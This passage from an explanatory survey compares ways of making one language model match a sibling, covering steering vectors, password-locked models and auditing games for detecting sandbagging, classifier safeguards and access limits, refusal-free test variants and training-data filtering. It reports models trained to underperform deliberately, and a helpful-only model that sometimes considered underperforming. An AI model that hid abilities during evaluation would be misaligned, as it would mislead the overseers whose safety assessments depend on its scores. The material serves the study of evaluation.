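One set of experiments transferred the habit of reasoning step by step between models. The source vector was the difference between the model's activations on a prompt that asked for reasoning and on one that asked only for the answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the vector came from a larger model in the same family. MATH is a collection of competition problems, and MATH500 is a subset of it.

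| Model (source of the vector) | Test | Prompt for the answer only | Same prompt with the vector | Prompt to reason step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-7B (14B) | GSM8K | 9.2 | 56.0 | 64.4 |
| Qwen1.5-7B (14B) | MATH | 8.0 | 20.1 | 17.9 |
| OLMo-2-7B (13B) | GSM8K | 10.0 | 36.1 | 53.8 |
| OLMo-2-7B (13B) | MATH | 9.7 | 14.3 | 15.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B (9B) | GSM8K | 5.8 | 9.5 | 13.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B (9B) | MATH | 6.2 | 6.4 | 8.9 |

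In the best-known result, a steering vector raised Qwen1.5-7B's score on MATH by 12.1 points. Asking the model to think step by step raised it by 9.9 points, 2.2 fewer than the vector. Balasubramanian and colleagues report 18 such comparisons across three model families, including those with vectors from smaller models. The prompt did better in 13, the vector did better in 4, and one was a tie.

The vector mostly did what a familiar instruction does, and usually less well. It is also unclear whether it transferred anything specific to the larger model. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen reasons well when prompted, so it could have supplied a similar contrast itself. In Gemma-2-2B, neither the prompt nor the vector helped much, which suggests that the model had little ability for either to bring out. Balasubramanian and colleagues also think their method can expose a dormant ability but can't add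 one.

#### Beyond a reasoning prompt

A harder experiment used the difference between a post-trained model and its base version. This time, all the models were prompted to reason step by step, so any gain had to be beyond what the prompt achieved. Balasubramanian and colleagues made one vector for each test from a few of its questions, and a general vector from a large set of other mathematics problems. The table shows average results across the four tests for two model families.

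| Base model (source of the vector) | No vector | Vector made for the test | General vector | Post-trained version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (14B) | 42.7 | 47.0 | 42.2 | 58.8 |
| Ministral-3-3B (8B) | 39.3 | 42.0 | 41.0 | 53.4 |
| Qwen3-14B (4B) | 50.9 | 52.7 | 57.3 | 53.4 |
| Ministral-3-8B (3B) | 41.9 | 45.2 | 45.1 | 56.0 |

With the better of the two vectors, Qwen3-4B recovered 27% of the gain from its own post-training, and the two Ministral models recovered 19% and 24%. Only Qwen3-14B appeared to gain more from a vector than from post-training, a result that Balasubramanian and colleagues emphasise. But the post-trained Qwen3-14B scored lower than the post-trained Qwen3-4B on all four tests, which is odd for a model more than three times the size. Something in the test conditions, such as the limit on answer length, may have lowered its scores. If so, the comparison understates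 what Qwen3-14B gains from post-training.

The small models look better when compared with a larger base model. Qwen3-4B closed about half the gap to the 14-billion-parameter base model, and Ministral-3-3B slightly overtook the 8-billion-parameter one. But post-training would have raised either small model well above that level, so a larger base model given the same prompt is an easy target.

Vectors usually worked better when transferred from a small model to a large one than the reverse. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that a large model contains most of the mechanisms of a smaller one, so it can respond to the small model's vector, while a vector from the large model may depend on mechanisms that the small one lacks. Bringing a small model up to a large one requires the second, usually less effective, kind of transfer. The general vector from Qwen3-14B raised Qwen3-4B's score by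 one or two points on two of the four tests but lowered it on the other two, so the average did not improve. Only the vectors made for each test raised the average.

Steering also made the models begin their answers in fewer different ways. Sinii and colleagues had found that part of the benefit of their trained vectors came from starting an answer with "To". A good opening may explain part of the gain here too.

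Other methods transfer more than a direction between models. Balasubramanian and colleagues describe one that takes the difference between the weights of two source models and adds it to the target's weights, which typically requires matching architectures or some corrective training. A more drastic method transplants whole modules from one network into another. Because these methods change the network itself, they might give a small model an ability it never had, so their success would not show that the ability was already there.

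## Can tests draw out an ability that a model was trained to hide?

When a steering vector from a larger model fails to improve a smaller one, either the smaller model lacks the ability or the vector is a poor way of bringing it out. Researchers can't tell which with an ordinary model, because nobody knows the best score it could reach. They therefore build test models with a known hidden ability, by training a model to do badly unless its prompt contains a password. They then measure how much of the ability a method restores without the password, using the score with the password as the maximum.

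The main motive for this work is safety testing. The UK AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* warns that models that underperform in tests (known as sandbagging) could lead to incorrect safety assessments and policy decisions. The difference between a locked model and its unlocked version is also known exactly, so the pair is useful for judging substitutes in general.

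### How a password lock works

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They count an ability as hidden if some reasonable prompt would bring it out but the evaluator doesn't know that prompt. A prompt isn't reasonable if it supplies the ability itself. For example, a reasonable prompt for translating French words could ask the model to act as a professional translator, but it couldn't include a French–English dictionary.

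To build a locked coding model, the researchers fine-tuned one copy of a Deepseek model with 7 billion weights on GPT-4's solutions to make it as good as possible. They also trained Pythia-1B, a much weaker model, to imitate that copy, so that it would at least attempt the problems. Then they fine-tuned the original Deepseek model on the strong copy's solutions to problems that included the password and Pythia's solutions to problems that didn't. The finished model wrote good code when the prompt included the password and imitated Pythia's poor code when it didn't.

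Greenblatt and colleagues made similar models for competition mathematics, for explaining mistakes in code, and for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. They used separate sets of questions to train each model to hide its ability, to try to recover that ability, and to measure the result.

### What fine-tuning restored

On the three tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than 4. MMLU needed a few hundred demonstrations. Each MMLU answer is a single letter, so each example carries little information and the model can easily memorise it.

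The effect also spread beyond the training examples. Fine-tuning on one branch of mathematics, or only on easy problems, usually unlocked the rest, and demonstrations from one task could unlock another. This happened even when each area had its own password.

Fine-tuning was unreliable when the demonstrations were poor. Locked models fine-tuned on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, did better than Llama 7B but often scored far lower than they did with the password, no matter how many examples they were given. This makes it harder to test the most capable models, because the only available demonstrations may come from a weaker source. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on answers from an earlier version.

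Fine-tuning on good demonstrations could also fall short if the model couldn't imitate them well. On the code explanations, fine-tuning on the reference answers left the locked model far below the ceiling. Fine-tuning on answers from the strong copy, which the locked model had already learned to imitate, brought it very close to the ceiling on every task.

Reinforcement learning needs only a way to recognise correct answers, not demonstrations. In one version, Greenblatt and colleagues had the locked model write 640 answers, fine-tuned it on the best 64, and repeated this 50 times. This restored most of the ability in coding and code explanation. It worked less well in mathematics because the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B, which is so bad at such problems that there were few correct answers to reinforce. A model locked to produce random tokens didn't recover at all.

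### Prompts and steering on locked models

*The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 paper by Hofstätter and colleagues, compared fine-tuning with prompting and steering on multiple-choice questions and code generation. It used password-locked models and a harder kind called circuit-broken models. These have a password lock plus extra training, so that their activations as well as their answers differ when the password is absent.

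According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), Hofstätter and colleagues found that prompting and fine-tuning could restore hidden abilities but steering could not, and that only fine-tuning worked on code. They therefore advised evaluators to fine-tune.

#### Copying a value from the honest state

Le and colleagues argue that steering failed because of the way it changed the activations. Ordinary steering adds the same vector to every activation, wherever that activation started. Reference-grafting instead sets the activation's position along the vector to a chosen value:

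h → h − (h·v)v + t\*v

Here v is the average difference between the model's activations when it answers honestly and when it underperforms, rescaled to length one. The product h·v measures how far the current activation h lies along that direction. The formula replaces this value with t\*, its average in the honest state, and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Grafting therefore copies only one number per layer, which is the same for every question. Le and colleagues chose the five layers where grafting brought the locked model's answers closest to its honest ones.

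In the locked version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the value was −28 without the password and +68 with it. As Le and colleagues raised the value from −28 towards +68, accuracy stayed low until about 61% of the way, or roughly +31, and then rose steeply. The lock therefore has a threshold, and setting the value to zero, as some steering methods do, leaves this model below it. In principle, adding a large enough vector would also cross the threshold, but grafting gives the right distance without a search.

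Le and colleagues locked eleven models on school science questions. The table shows the share of the gap that three methods recovered for six of them.

| Locked model | Grafting | Fine-tuning | Setting the value to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 98% | 102% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 94% | 100% | 6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 101% | 101% | 77% |
| Llama-3-8B | 96% | 92% | 68% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 98% | 90% | 25% |
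| Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 100% | 101% |

Across all eleven, grafting recovered 94% to 101% and fine-tuning 90% to 103%. In the locked models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, grafting recovered 99% and 94% for two Mistral models, but only 44% for Gemma-2-9B. For locked coding ability, it recovered 92% to 105% in three models specialised in code. In Qwen3-4B, a general model, it recovered 39% and lowered the coding score with the password by 22 points.

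The hidden ability was hard to recover from circuit-broken models. On one that Le and colleagues built, grafting slightly lowered the score, and fine-tuning recovered at most 19% of the gap. On one that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, grafting seemed to recover 89% of the gap when the test read only the model's preferred answer letter. But when the model wrote freely, much of its text was incoherent, and grafting recovered 35% of the gap with coherent answers.

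#### Would an evaluator have the honest value?

The honest value in the main experiments came from running the locked model with its password. An evaluator who had the password could use it instead of grafting.

Le and colleagues reply that a small amount of honest behaviour is enough. Two pairs of honest and underperforming examples recovered 97% of the performance gap, and five pairs recovered all of it. The examples can come from a harmless subject, since a direction computed from a handful of examples on school science questions recovered about 90% of the gap for hidden knowledge of hazardous biology.

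However, the examples must come from the same kind of sandbagging. A direction computed by telling a model to answer wrongly recovered almost none of the ability that fine-tuning had locked. When Le and colleagues obtained the honest value without using the password, grafting recovered only about 28%. That figure is the closest to what an outside evaluator could expect.

The comparison with fine-tuning is therefore uneven. Fine-tuning needed correct answers but no password. Grafting needed no answer key, but Le and colleagues chose the layers using the unlocked model's answers, which were nearly all correct and so served much the same purpose. The experiment shows that a very small change to the activations can unlock these models, but not that an evaluator could find that change as easily as fine-tune the model.

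#### Switching off attention heads

In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) approximated the honest state without the password. They began the locked model's reply with a short phrase that commits it to giving the correct answer, a technique called prefill. This restored part of the hidden ability, so they used the resulting activations in place of honest ones.

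Niyigaba and colleagues then studied the model's attention heads, the parts of each layer that carry information from one token to another. They measured how closely the outputs of each pair of heads varied together across a set of questions, and grouped the heads that tended to vary together. These groups became less tightly connected during sandbagging. They picked the heads that lost the most connections within their group and set their outputs to zero at the last token of the prompt. In a stronger version, they used correct demonstrations to train a small set of adjustable numbers on those heads.

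They tested both versions on the Mistral models from *The Elicitation Game*. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | Locked, base | Locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Five examples, selected heads off | 58.4 | 52.7 | 27.0 | 28.1 |
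| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Training only the selected heads | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

On the password-locked models, five examples in the prompt did about as well as training the selected heads, or better. Also switching heads off added little more than a point. Targeting the heads made a clear difference only on the circuit-broken instruct model, where training them scored about 10 points above full fine-tuning.

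Fine-tuning looks far weaker here than in the earlier studies, probably because it had so little data. In their main experiments, Niyigaba and colleagues fine-tuned on only four demonstrations, all from MMLU, whereas Greenblatt and colleagues had needed a few hundred to recover a model's hidden ability on that kind of question. If the locked models also got only four, the table shows that fine-tuning works poorly with a handful of multiple-choice examples, but it is little evidence of what fine-tuning can do with more data.

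Simple prompts also did not work as reliably on models without these locks. Niyigaba and colleagues tried the same methods on ordinary models instructed to answer wrongly. On MMLU, five correct examples raised Qwen3-32B's score from 27% to 73% but lowered Mistral-24B's from 24% to 16%. Llama-3.3-70B scored 20% with the examples alone and 47% when the selected heads were also switched off.

### Testing without knowing what is hidden

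In all of these experiments, the researchers knew which models were hiding something. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise, led by the UK AI Security Institute, in which the testers did not know. One team prepared five models, and another had to work out which were sandbagging and on which tasks.

Two of the five models had been trained to hide abilities. Cedar, a Llama model with 70 billion weights, imitated an 8-billion-weight Llama model on most tasks unless it saw a password. Oak, made from the same large model, underperformed only on hacking challenges. The other three didn't hide abilities, but the first team had trained distracting habits into two of them, such as overusing double negatives.

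The testers could not train the models at first, so they relied heavily on prompts. They tried worked examples and sixteen system prompts, expecting a sandbagging model to improve more than an honest one. But Cedar improved less than two honest models did. Some prompts unrelated to the task also raised honest models' scores, and different models responded to different prompts, so the testers never found a way to tell a suspicious improvement from an innocent one. They did suspect Oak after a prompt raised its hacking score by 8 points. Overall, they classified one of the five models correctly.

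In the second phase, the testers could fine-tune the models. For each task, they trained a model repeatedly on one successful transcript from Claude Opus 4. Cedar's scores rose above those it reached with the password, and the testers classified it correctly. They ran out of time to train Oak on a hacking transcript, but a later analysis found that this would have raised its score by about 35 points. In the end, they classified two of the five models correctly.

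Training was therefore much better than prompting at restoring hidden performance, but it often improved models that had no hidden ability. One such model gained 10 points on graduate-level science questions. Several reached nearly 100% at noughts and crosses, where the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves in the transcript. Training raised Oak's score by 35 points, but its password raised it by only 13, so the gain from training overstates how much performance the lock had hidden. The testers also kept whichever stage of training scored highest on the test itself, which makes gains look larger. A higher score after fine-tuning is thus weak evidence of a hidden ability and a poor measure of its size.

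The exercise also showed that training a model on one task did not always unlock another. Training Cedar on a science question raised its hacking score by 17 points, but training Oak on other tasks did not improve its hacking. Greenblatt and colleagues had seen broad unlocking in models whose locks covered whole fields. For a narrow lock like Oak's, evaluators may need a demonstration of the exact task, and for open-ended work such as research, there may be no reliable demonstration.

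### Telling elicitation from teaching

Fine-tuning can both reveal an ability and teach one, so it would help to know how much training is too much to count as elicitation. Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, measured this by limiting how many of a model's weights could change. They trained only a randomly chosen set of weights and compared the result with full fine-tuning.

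Training 10 to 100 weights recovered up to 50% of the gap between the pretrained model and the fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95% took thousands to tens of thousands of weights. At 16 bits each, 100 weights hold 200 bytes, about as much as two lines of text. Most of what the model needed must therefore already have been present in the pretrained model, as with the small vectors of Sinii and colleagues. Part of the gap may also have come from answer format, which a pretrained model can learn with very little training.

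The number of weights is a rough measure, because many weights may together store very little. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes measuring information directly. The model predicts each training answer before learning from it, and the lower the probability it gives the answer, the more bits the answer takes to record. The excess description length is the total of these bits over the training run, minus the bits that the finished model would still need for the same answers. It estimates how much the model learned that also applies to new examples.

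When a model already has an ability, this total should be small compared with the improvement, and each further example should add less than the one before. Teaching a new ability should take many more bits. The paper describes a check in which pretraining a model on related tasks made later training look like elicitation instead of teaching. *Bits That Count*, a 2026 conference paper that uses the same measure, reports that a few bits from a single example can often unlock a large part of a model's best performance. This is consistent with the results of Greenblatt and colleagues, who unlocked coding and mathematics with single demonstrations.

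The measure could help with some of the false alarms in the institute's exercise, but not all, because an honest model with a poor default prompt may also need only a few bits of information to improve. If a few bits are enough, the ability was easy to draw out, but this doesn't show why it hadn't appeared before.

### From artificial locks to real differences

Password locks may be easier to undo than the differences between real sibling models. Le and colleagues created their locks with only 160 to 240 training questions. Full post-training, such as the kind METR credited with 26 points on agent tasks, is far more extensive, so a few examples may not produce or reverse its effects as easily.

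Greenblatt and colleagues tested whether a more deeply trained lock is harder to remove, using very small models (18 million weights) that applied sequences of simple functions to strings of digits. They locked some models with a short fine-tune and trained others with the lock from the start. The second group needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock. Among models locked by fine-tuning, those with more lock training were also harder to unlock. The number of demonstrations was still small in every case, which suggests that fine-tuning can remove a deeper lock but needs more demonstrations to do so. However, a toy task with digits is very different from a language model's post-training.

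Unlike a real sibling, a locked model is also trained on many examples of the hidden behaviour, each with the password, which reinforce the ability. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that abilities hidden for other reasons may be less prominent and so harder to bring out. If a developer has kept an ability out of a model by filtering the training data, there may be nothing to bring out.

Le and colleagues hid the ability in a somewhat more natural way, using reinforcement learning to make models answer wrongly whenever the prompt suggested an evaluation. Grafting recovered 95% to 101% of the gap in three model families, again with the models' own honest behaviour as the reference. When they trained a similar model to write its answers freely instead of choosing a letter, grafting failed to restore fluent, correct answers in three of four usable runs. Taylor and colleagues suggest that a model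 which underperforms in pursuit of a goal might actively resist elicitation. They could not test this because their models followed a fixed habit.

The gains from steering are much smaller in ordinary models. In *Query-Adaptive Neuron Steering for LLMs*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small network that uses a model's activations on each question to select which of the model's internal units to amplify. They applied it to seven models of 3 to 32 billion weights, none of which had a lock. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro rose by 1.1 to 6.9 points, even though the small network had trained on 70% of that benchmark's questions. On other benchmarks, it usually changed scores by less than 3 points, and sometimes lowered them. In the eleven models that Le and colleagues locked on school science questions, grafting had restored at least 75 points. The tests and methods differ, and a better method might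 produce larger gains in ordinary models. But the contrast is consistent with ordinary models giving most of their wrong answers because they lack the ability to answer correctly, and relatively few because they have an ability that steering could switch on.

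## Can a restricted model be made to match its less restricted sibling?

Developers also restrict the models they release, mostly for safety. These restrictions are often outside the weights, whereas a password lock is in them. Whether a prompt could make a restricted model match a less restricted sibling depends largely on where the restriction is.

| Where the restriction is | Does the model that answers have the ability? | What a prompt can do |
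|---|---|---|
| Refusals learned in training | Usually | Make the model more or less cautious |
| Filters outside the model | Not if a weaker model answers instead | Add nothing to the weaker model's ability |
| Knowledge left out of training | No | Supply missing facts as text |
| Limits on who has access | Yes, but the user can't reach it | Nothing |

### One model with two sets of safeguards

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are a useful test case because they have the same weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models describes the additional safeguards on Fable 5, the public version. Separate classifiers check for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or building frontier AI models, and for distillation, meaning attempts to copy the model's abilities into another one. In Anthropic's apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answers flagged requests and the app notifies the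 user. Anthropic's system blocks flagged requests from developers' own software by default, but developers can choose to have another model answer them.

Anthropic reported at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and that Fable 5 performed effectively the same as Mythos 5 in the rest. The share is much higher for people working in the restricted fields. On ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can exploit known software flaws, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs.

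The table shows how much ability is at stake on cybersecurity tests. All scores are percentages, from runs with the safeguards off.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (graded steps completed) | 78 | 40 |
| OSS-Fuzz (targets with at least partial success) | 80.0 | 61.5 |
| CyberGym (known flaws reproduced) | 83.8 | 78.1 |
| Firefox 147 (attempts with full success) | 88.4 | 8.8 |
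| CyScenarioBench (multi-stage scenarios completed) | 47.0 | 24.4 |

The CyScenarioBench scores come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published a month later. That document gives Opus 4.8 only 38.5% on OSS-Fuzz. Since 38.5 and 61.5 add up to 100, the 38.5% is probably the percentage of targets on which Opus 4.8 had no success.

Anthropic published no separate scores for Fable 5 on these tests, but it says Fable 5 performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks because the classifiers flagged those tasks so consistently. If we treat Opus 4.8 as the weaker model and Mythos 5 as the stronger one, Fable 5's recovered share is about 0 on cybersecurity and about 1 on most other work, with the same weights throughout. We infer the 0 from how often the classifiers intervened. On ExploitBench, they intervened after 27 turns on average, in runs of up to 300 turns,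 so Fable 5 did some of the early work itself.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have almost the same disposition, so the gap between them is not a difference in willingness to do this work, which better instructions might close. Anthropic gave both models a large set of harmful requests in seven languages, without a system prompt. Fable 5 responded harmlessly to 96.94% and Mythos 5 to 97.09%, a difference within the margin of error. Mythos 5 has also kept the refusals it learned in training. As a coding agent without any filters, it refused about 90% of malicious cybersecurity requests.

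The gap exists because a different model handles requests that a classifier flags. No instruction to Fable 5 can make Opus 4.8 more capable, and a prompt written for Opus 4.8 has the same limits as the Fable 5 prompt that some users borrowed for it. Activation steering isn't an option either, because both models are closed.

Anthropic can change a model's classifiers without changing its weights. It gave Claude Opus 5 nearly the same cybersecurity classifiers as Fable 5, but allowed all users to look for flaws in source code, which is a normal part of writing secure software. The classifiers still block searches for flaws in compiled programs, because attackers do this more often than defenders.

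### Limits on who has access

At launch, Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend critical software. It also planned to give selected biology researchers a version with the biology and chemistry filters off and the cybersecurity filters on. For Opus 5, security professionals can apply for exemptions from some of the filters. One set of weights can therefore behave like several models, depending on who is using it.

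Prompts don't get around this kind of restriction, because Anthropic grants access by vetting people and organisations. If two users sent the same request, the approved one would get an answer from Mythos 5 and the other would get one from Opus 4.8.

Anthropic's access conditions can also deter evaluators. It stores all requests to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days to investigate misuse. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs abstract reasoning tests, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because it did not want to hand over its private questions.

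### Scoring the tasks that Fable 5 did not answer

Evaluators who tested Fable 5 had to decide how to score the tasks that its safeguards blocked or rerouted to Opus 4.8. They could credit Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's answers, count every refusal as a failure, or score only the tasks that Fable 5 completed alone.

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, counted Opus 4.8's answers towards Fable 5's score on its Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests. These answers covered about 8% of the tasks. Fable 5 came first with 64.9, 3.5% higher than Opus 4.8's own score.

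Vals AI, another evaluation company, published its results both ways, once with Opus 4.8's answers included and once with refusals counted as failures. Fable 5's score on the overall index hardly changed, at 75.14% and 74.92% respectively. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, its score fell from 93.18% to 55.56% and its rank from second to 94th. Opus 4.8 must therefore have produced about 40% of the correct answers in the higher score. Neither GPQA score is a good measure of the scientific knowledge in Fable 5's weights, since the first includes another model's work and the second treats blocked questions as wrong answers.

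Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for AI agents, separated the tasks that Fable 5 completed alone from those that Opus 4.8 finished.

| Tasks | Fable 5 | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed by Fable 5 alone | 22.8% | 23.8% | 15.8% |
| All tasks, including those passed to Opus 4.8 | 22.0% | 24.0% | – |

Here the choice of method widened GPT-5.5's lead over Fable 5 from one point to two. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 took over. That isn't a clean measure of how much the safeguards reduced performance, because the classifiers flagged particular kinds of task, which may have been harder or easier than the others.

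Which score to use depends on the purpose. Someone choosing a model for an app needs the combined result, because app users receive Opus 4.8's answers too. A developer who hasn't set up a fallback needs the result that counts refusals as failures. Mythos 5's scores would be the best evidence of what the shared weights can do, but outside evaluators had no general access to that model. The first two scores can also change without new training, whenever Anthropic adjusts its classifiers.

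### System prompts that add restrictions

Refusals learned in training are part of the model's own disposition, so a prompt has more influence over them. Developers use prompts to make models more cautious. In Anthropic's tests of harmful requests, using the Claude app's system prompt raised Fable 5's rate of harmless responses from 96.94% to 98.51%, which roughly halved the rate of harmful ones. The prompt probably made most of the difference, because Opus 4.8 improved by a similar amount in the app, from 97.46% to 98.79%. Fable 5 could also pass flagged requests to Opus 4.8 in the app, which might explain part of its improvement.

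The additional caution slightly increased Fable 5's refusals of sensitive but acceptable requests, from 0.01% without a system prompt to 0.49% in the app.

The effect was larger in longer conversations. Anthropic had another model play a user at risk of suicide or self-harm, and graded whether the tested model responded appropriately throughout. Fable 5 did so in 58% of conversations without a system prompt (±14 points) and in 96% with the app's prompt (±6). Mythos Preview, an earlier model, scored 70% without a prompt. The app's prompt therefore more than offset the newer model's apparent decline.

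Anthropic had rewritten the prompt before launch to address specific faults its reviewers had found. The changes made the model less likely to suggest substitutes for self-harm, a practice that clinicians dispute, or to mention a diagnosis that the user had not mentioned. They also partly corrected its habit of agreeing with users who avoided professional help. The prompt was a quick repair, but some learned responses were hard to change with instructions. The model sometimes endorsed self-harm as an effective way of coping, and the prompt had less effect on this. Anthropic is considering a correction in training for future models.

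The same approach doesn't help every model. In long conversations about child safety, Fable 5's rate of appropriate responses rose from 88% to 96% in the app, but the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older and smaller model, fell from 92% to 85%. Anthropic reported that Opus 5 also handled harmful requests better with the app's safety instructions, in both single exchanges and longer conversations.

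These gains come from the app's prompt, so a company that builds its own product on Fable 5 starts without them. Anthropic advises such companies to write comparable instructions. Restrictions that apply wherever the model runs have to come from training.

### Testing versions without refusals

Trained refusals make it hard to measure what a model could do if misused. If a model declines a dangerous task, the tester doesn't learn whether it could have done it. Prompts can't settle this, because a failed prompt doesn't show that the model lacks the ability. Developers therefore also test "helpful-only" versions, trained to answer without refusing.

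For example, Anthropic tested whether Opus 5 could run a harmful influence campaign without human help. The finished model refused, which left its ability unknown. The helpful-only version attempted the task but performed well below the level needed, so the finished model also appears to lack the ability.

Another reason not to rely on refusals in an open-weight model is that anyone can download it and weaken its trained refusals by altering its internals, and the developer can't recall the copies. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers two open-weight models, concludes that a proper assessment must include versions that a malicious user could feasibly make.

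*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this before releasing the larger model. OpenAI trained versions that almost never refused, and trained some of them further to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity. It did not release any of these versions.

The public version's scores can be very misleading. It scored 0 on one set of long biology questions because it refused to answer, while the modified version scored above human experts. Part of this gain came from removing the refusals and part from the additional training, so the gain doesn't measure only the ability that refusals had hidden.

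The released model had never refused the cybersecurity test tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Additional cybersecurity training raised the scores only slightly, within the margin of error. The model failed mostly because of general weaknesses as an agent, such as poor use of time and tools.

Wallace and colleagues compared the modified versions with o3, a stronger closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. The modified versions did worse than o3 on nearly all of OpenAI's tests and about as well on a set of outside biology tests. OpenAI concluded that even after this training, the larger open model did not reach the High level.

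The study is better evidence than a series of prompts, but it still only estimates the worst case. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that larger training sets or better software around the model might have produced higher scores. They also didn't modify the other open models in the comparison, so it probably overstated how capable OpenAI's model was relative to them.

A helpful-only version may not be a perfect stand-in either. Anthropic used an early one for much of its biology testing of Mythos 5 and found that it still sometimes considered refusing or underperforming. Anthropic judged that this didn't affect its conclusions, but it hadn't directly compared this version with the finished model.

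### Knowledge left out of training

A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. OpenAI filtered hazardous material from the pretraining data of its open models and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues checked the effect of the halving by comparing the larger open model with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without the reduction. With refusals removed from both, the open model's biology scores were as high as its general ability would predict, so the halving, at least, did little to reduce what the model knew.

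O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered much more strictly and tested the results on models trained from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and 550 billion tokens of training data. The first was trained on unfiltered data. For the second, they removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list associated with dangerous biology. This excluded 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. The third had the same filter in the main stage, but in the final stage a small classifier checked the documents with listed terms and kept those it classified as harmless, which lowered the share removed in that stage to 5%.

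The researchers measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test whose questions are harmless in themselves but related to biological threats. Always picking the longest of the four answers gives a score of 46%, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which they never show the model the options together, and instead compare the probability it assigns to each one.

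The filtered models did no better than chance on this second version, and they scored lower than the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice version. Their performance on unrelated subjects, common sense and reading comprehension was not noticeably worse.

The missing knowledge was also hard to put back. O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of text on the removed subjects, over 10,000 steps, and they still resisted relearning the material. Safeguards added after pretraining had failed with less than a tenth as much training. In password-locked models, by contrast, a single demonstration often restored most of the hidden ability. This is good evidence that the knowledge was missing from the filtered models and not just hidden. But O'Brien and colleagues note that 10,000 steps is not much training in absolute terms, and that the main obstacle to going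 further may be the cost of good training text.

#### When the prompt contains the missing facts

A prompt could still supply the information directly. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Both the filtered models and the unfiltered model did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Lampinen and colleagues also found that models can readily use new facts in a prompt. A filtered model with a search tool may therefore regain some of what the filter removed.

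The test was easy, though. The questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract, so the model mainly had to find an answer in a short passage. Work in an unfamiliar field also involves knowing what to look for and combining many sources, which the experiment didn't test. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person with the same search tool could often find the passage without a model.

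A developer that keeps its weights private could even benefit from a filtered model's use of supplied facts. O'Brien and colleagues suggest training one filtered model for everyone and connecting it to a database of sensitive knowledge only for trusted users. The less restricted version would then differ from the public one only in the text it could read. The right prompt could largely remove this difference, unlike the gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8.

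#### Facts and tendencies

Filtering seems to work less well on a model's behaviour than on its knowledge. In earlier work by other researchers, models pretrained without toxic and harmful text were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because precise scientific facts appear in few documents, so removing those documents can remove the facts, while being rude or agreeing to a harmful request takes no special knowledge and can be learned from many kinds of text. Some exposure to bad behaviour may also help a model learn what to avoid.

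This explanation is still speculative. The main experiment is also limited because its models were small, had not been trained to follow instructions, and were weaker than other open models of their size. A much larger model might work out some of the missing facts from related subjects that the filter left in, and multiple-choice biology questions are a poor test of whether it could.

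## Does a prompted or steered character hold like a trained one?

Character should be one of the easiest differences between sibling models to imitate. A model needs no new facts to sound kind or sarcastic, and a short description is usually enough to produce either tone. It is harder to keep the model in character when the conversation runs long, the user pushes against the character or the task changes.

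### Training a character

Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI train their assistants' characters but have not published their full methods. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) released an open method in *Open Character Training*. They trained eleven versions of each of three small instruction-trained models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B), one for each character. The characters included a sarcastic one, a loving one and a "misaligned" one that hides harmful advice behind a helpful manner.

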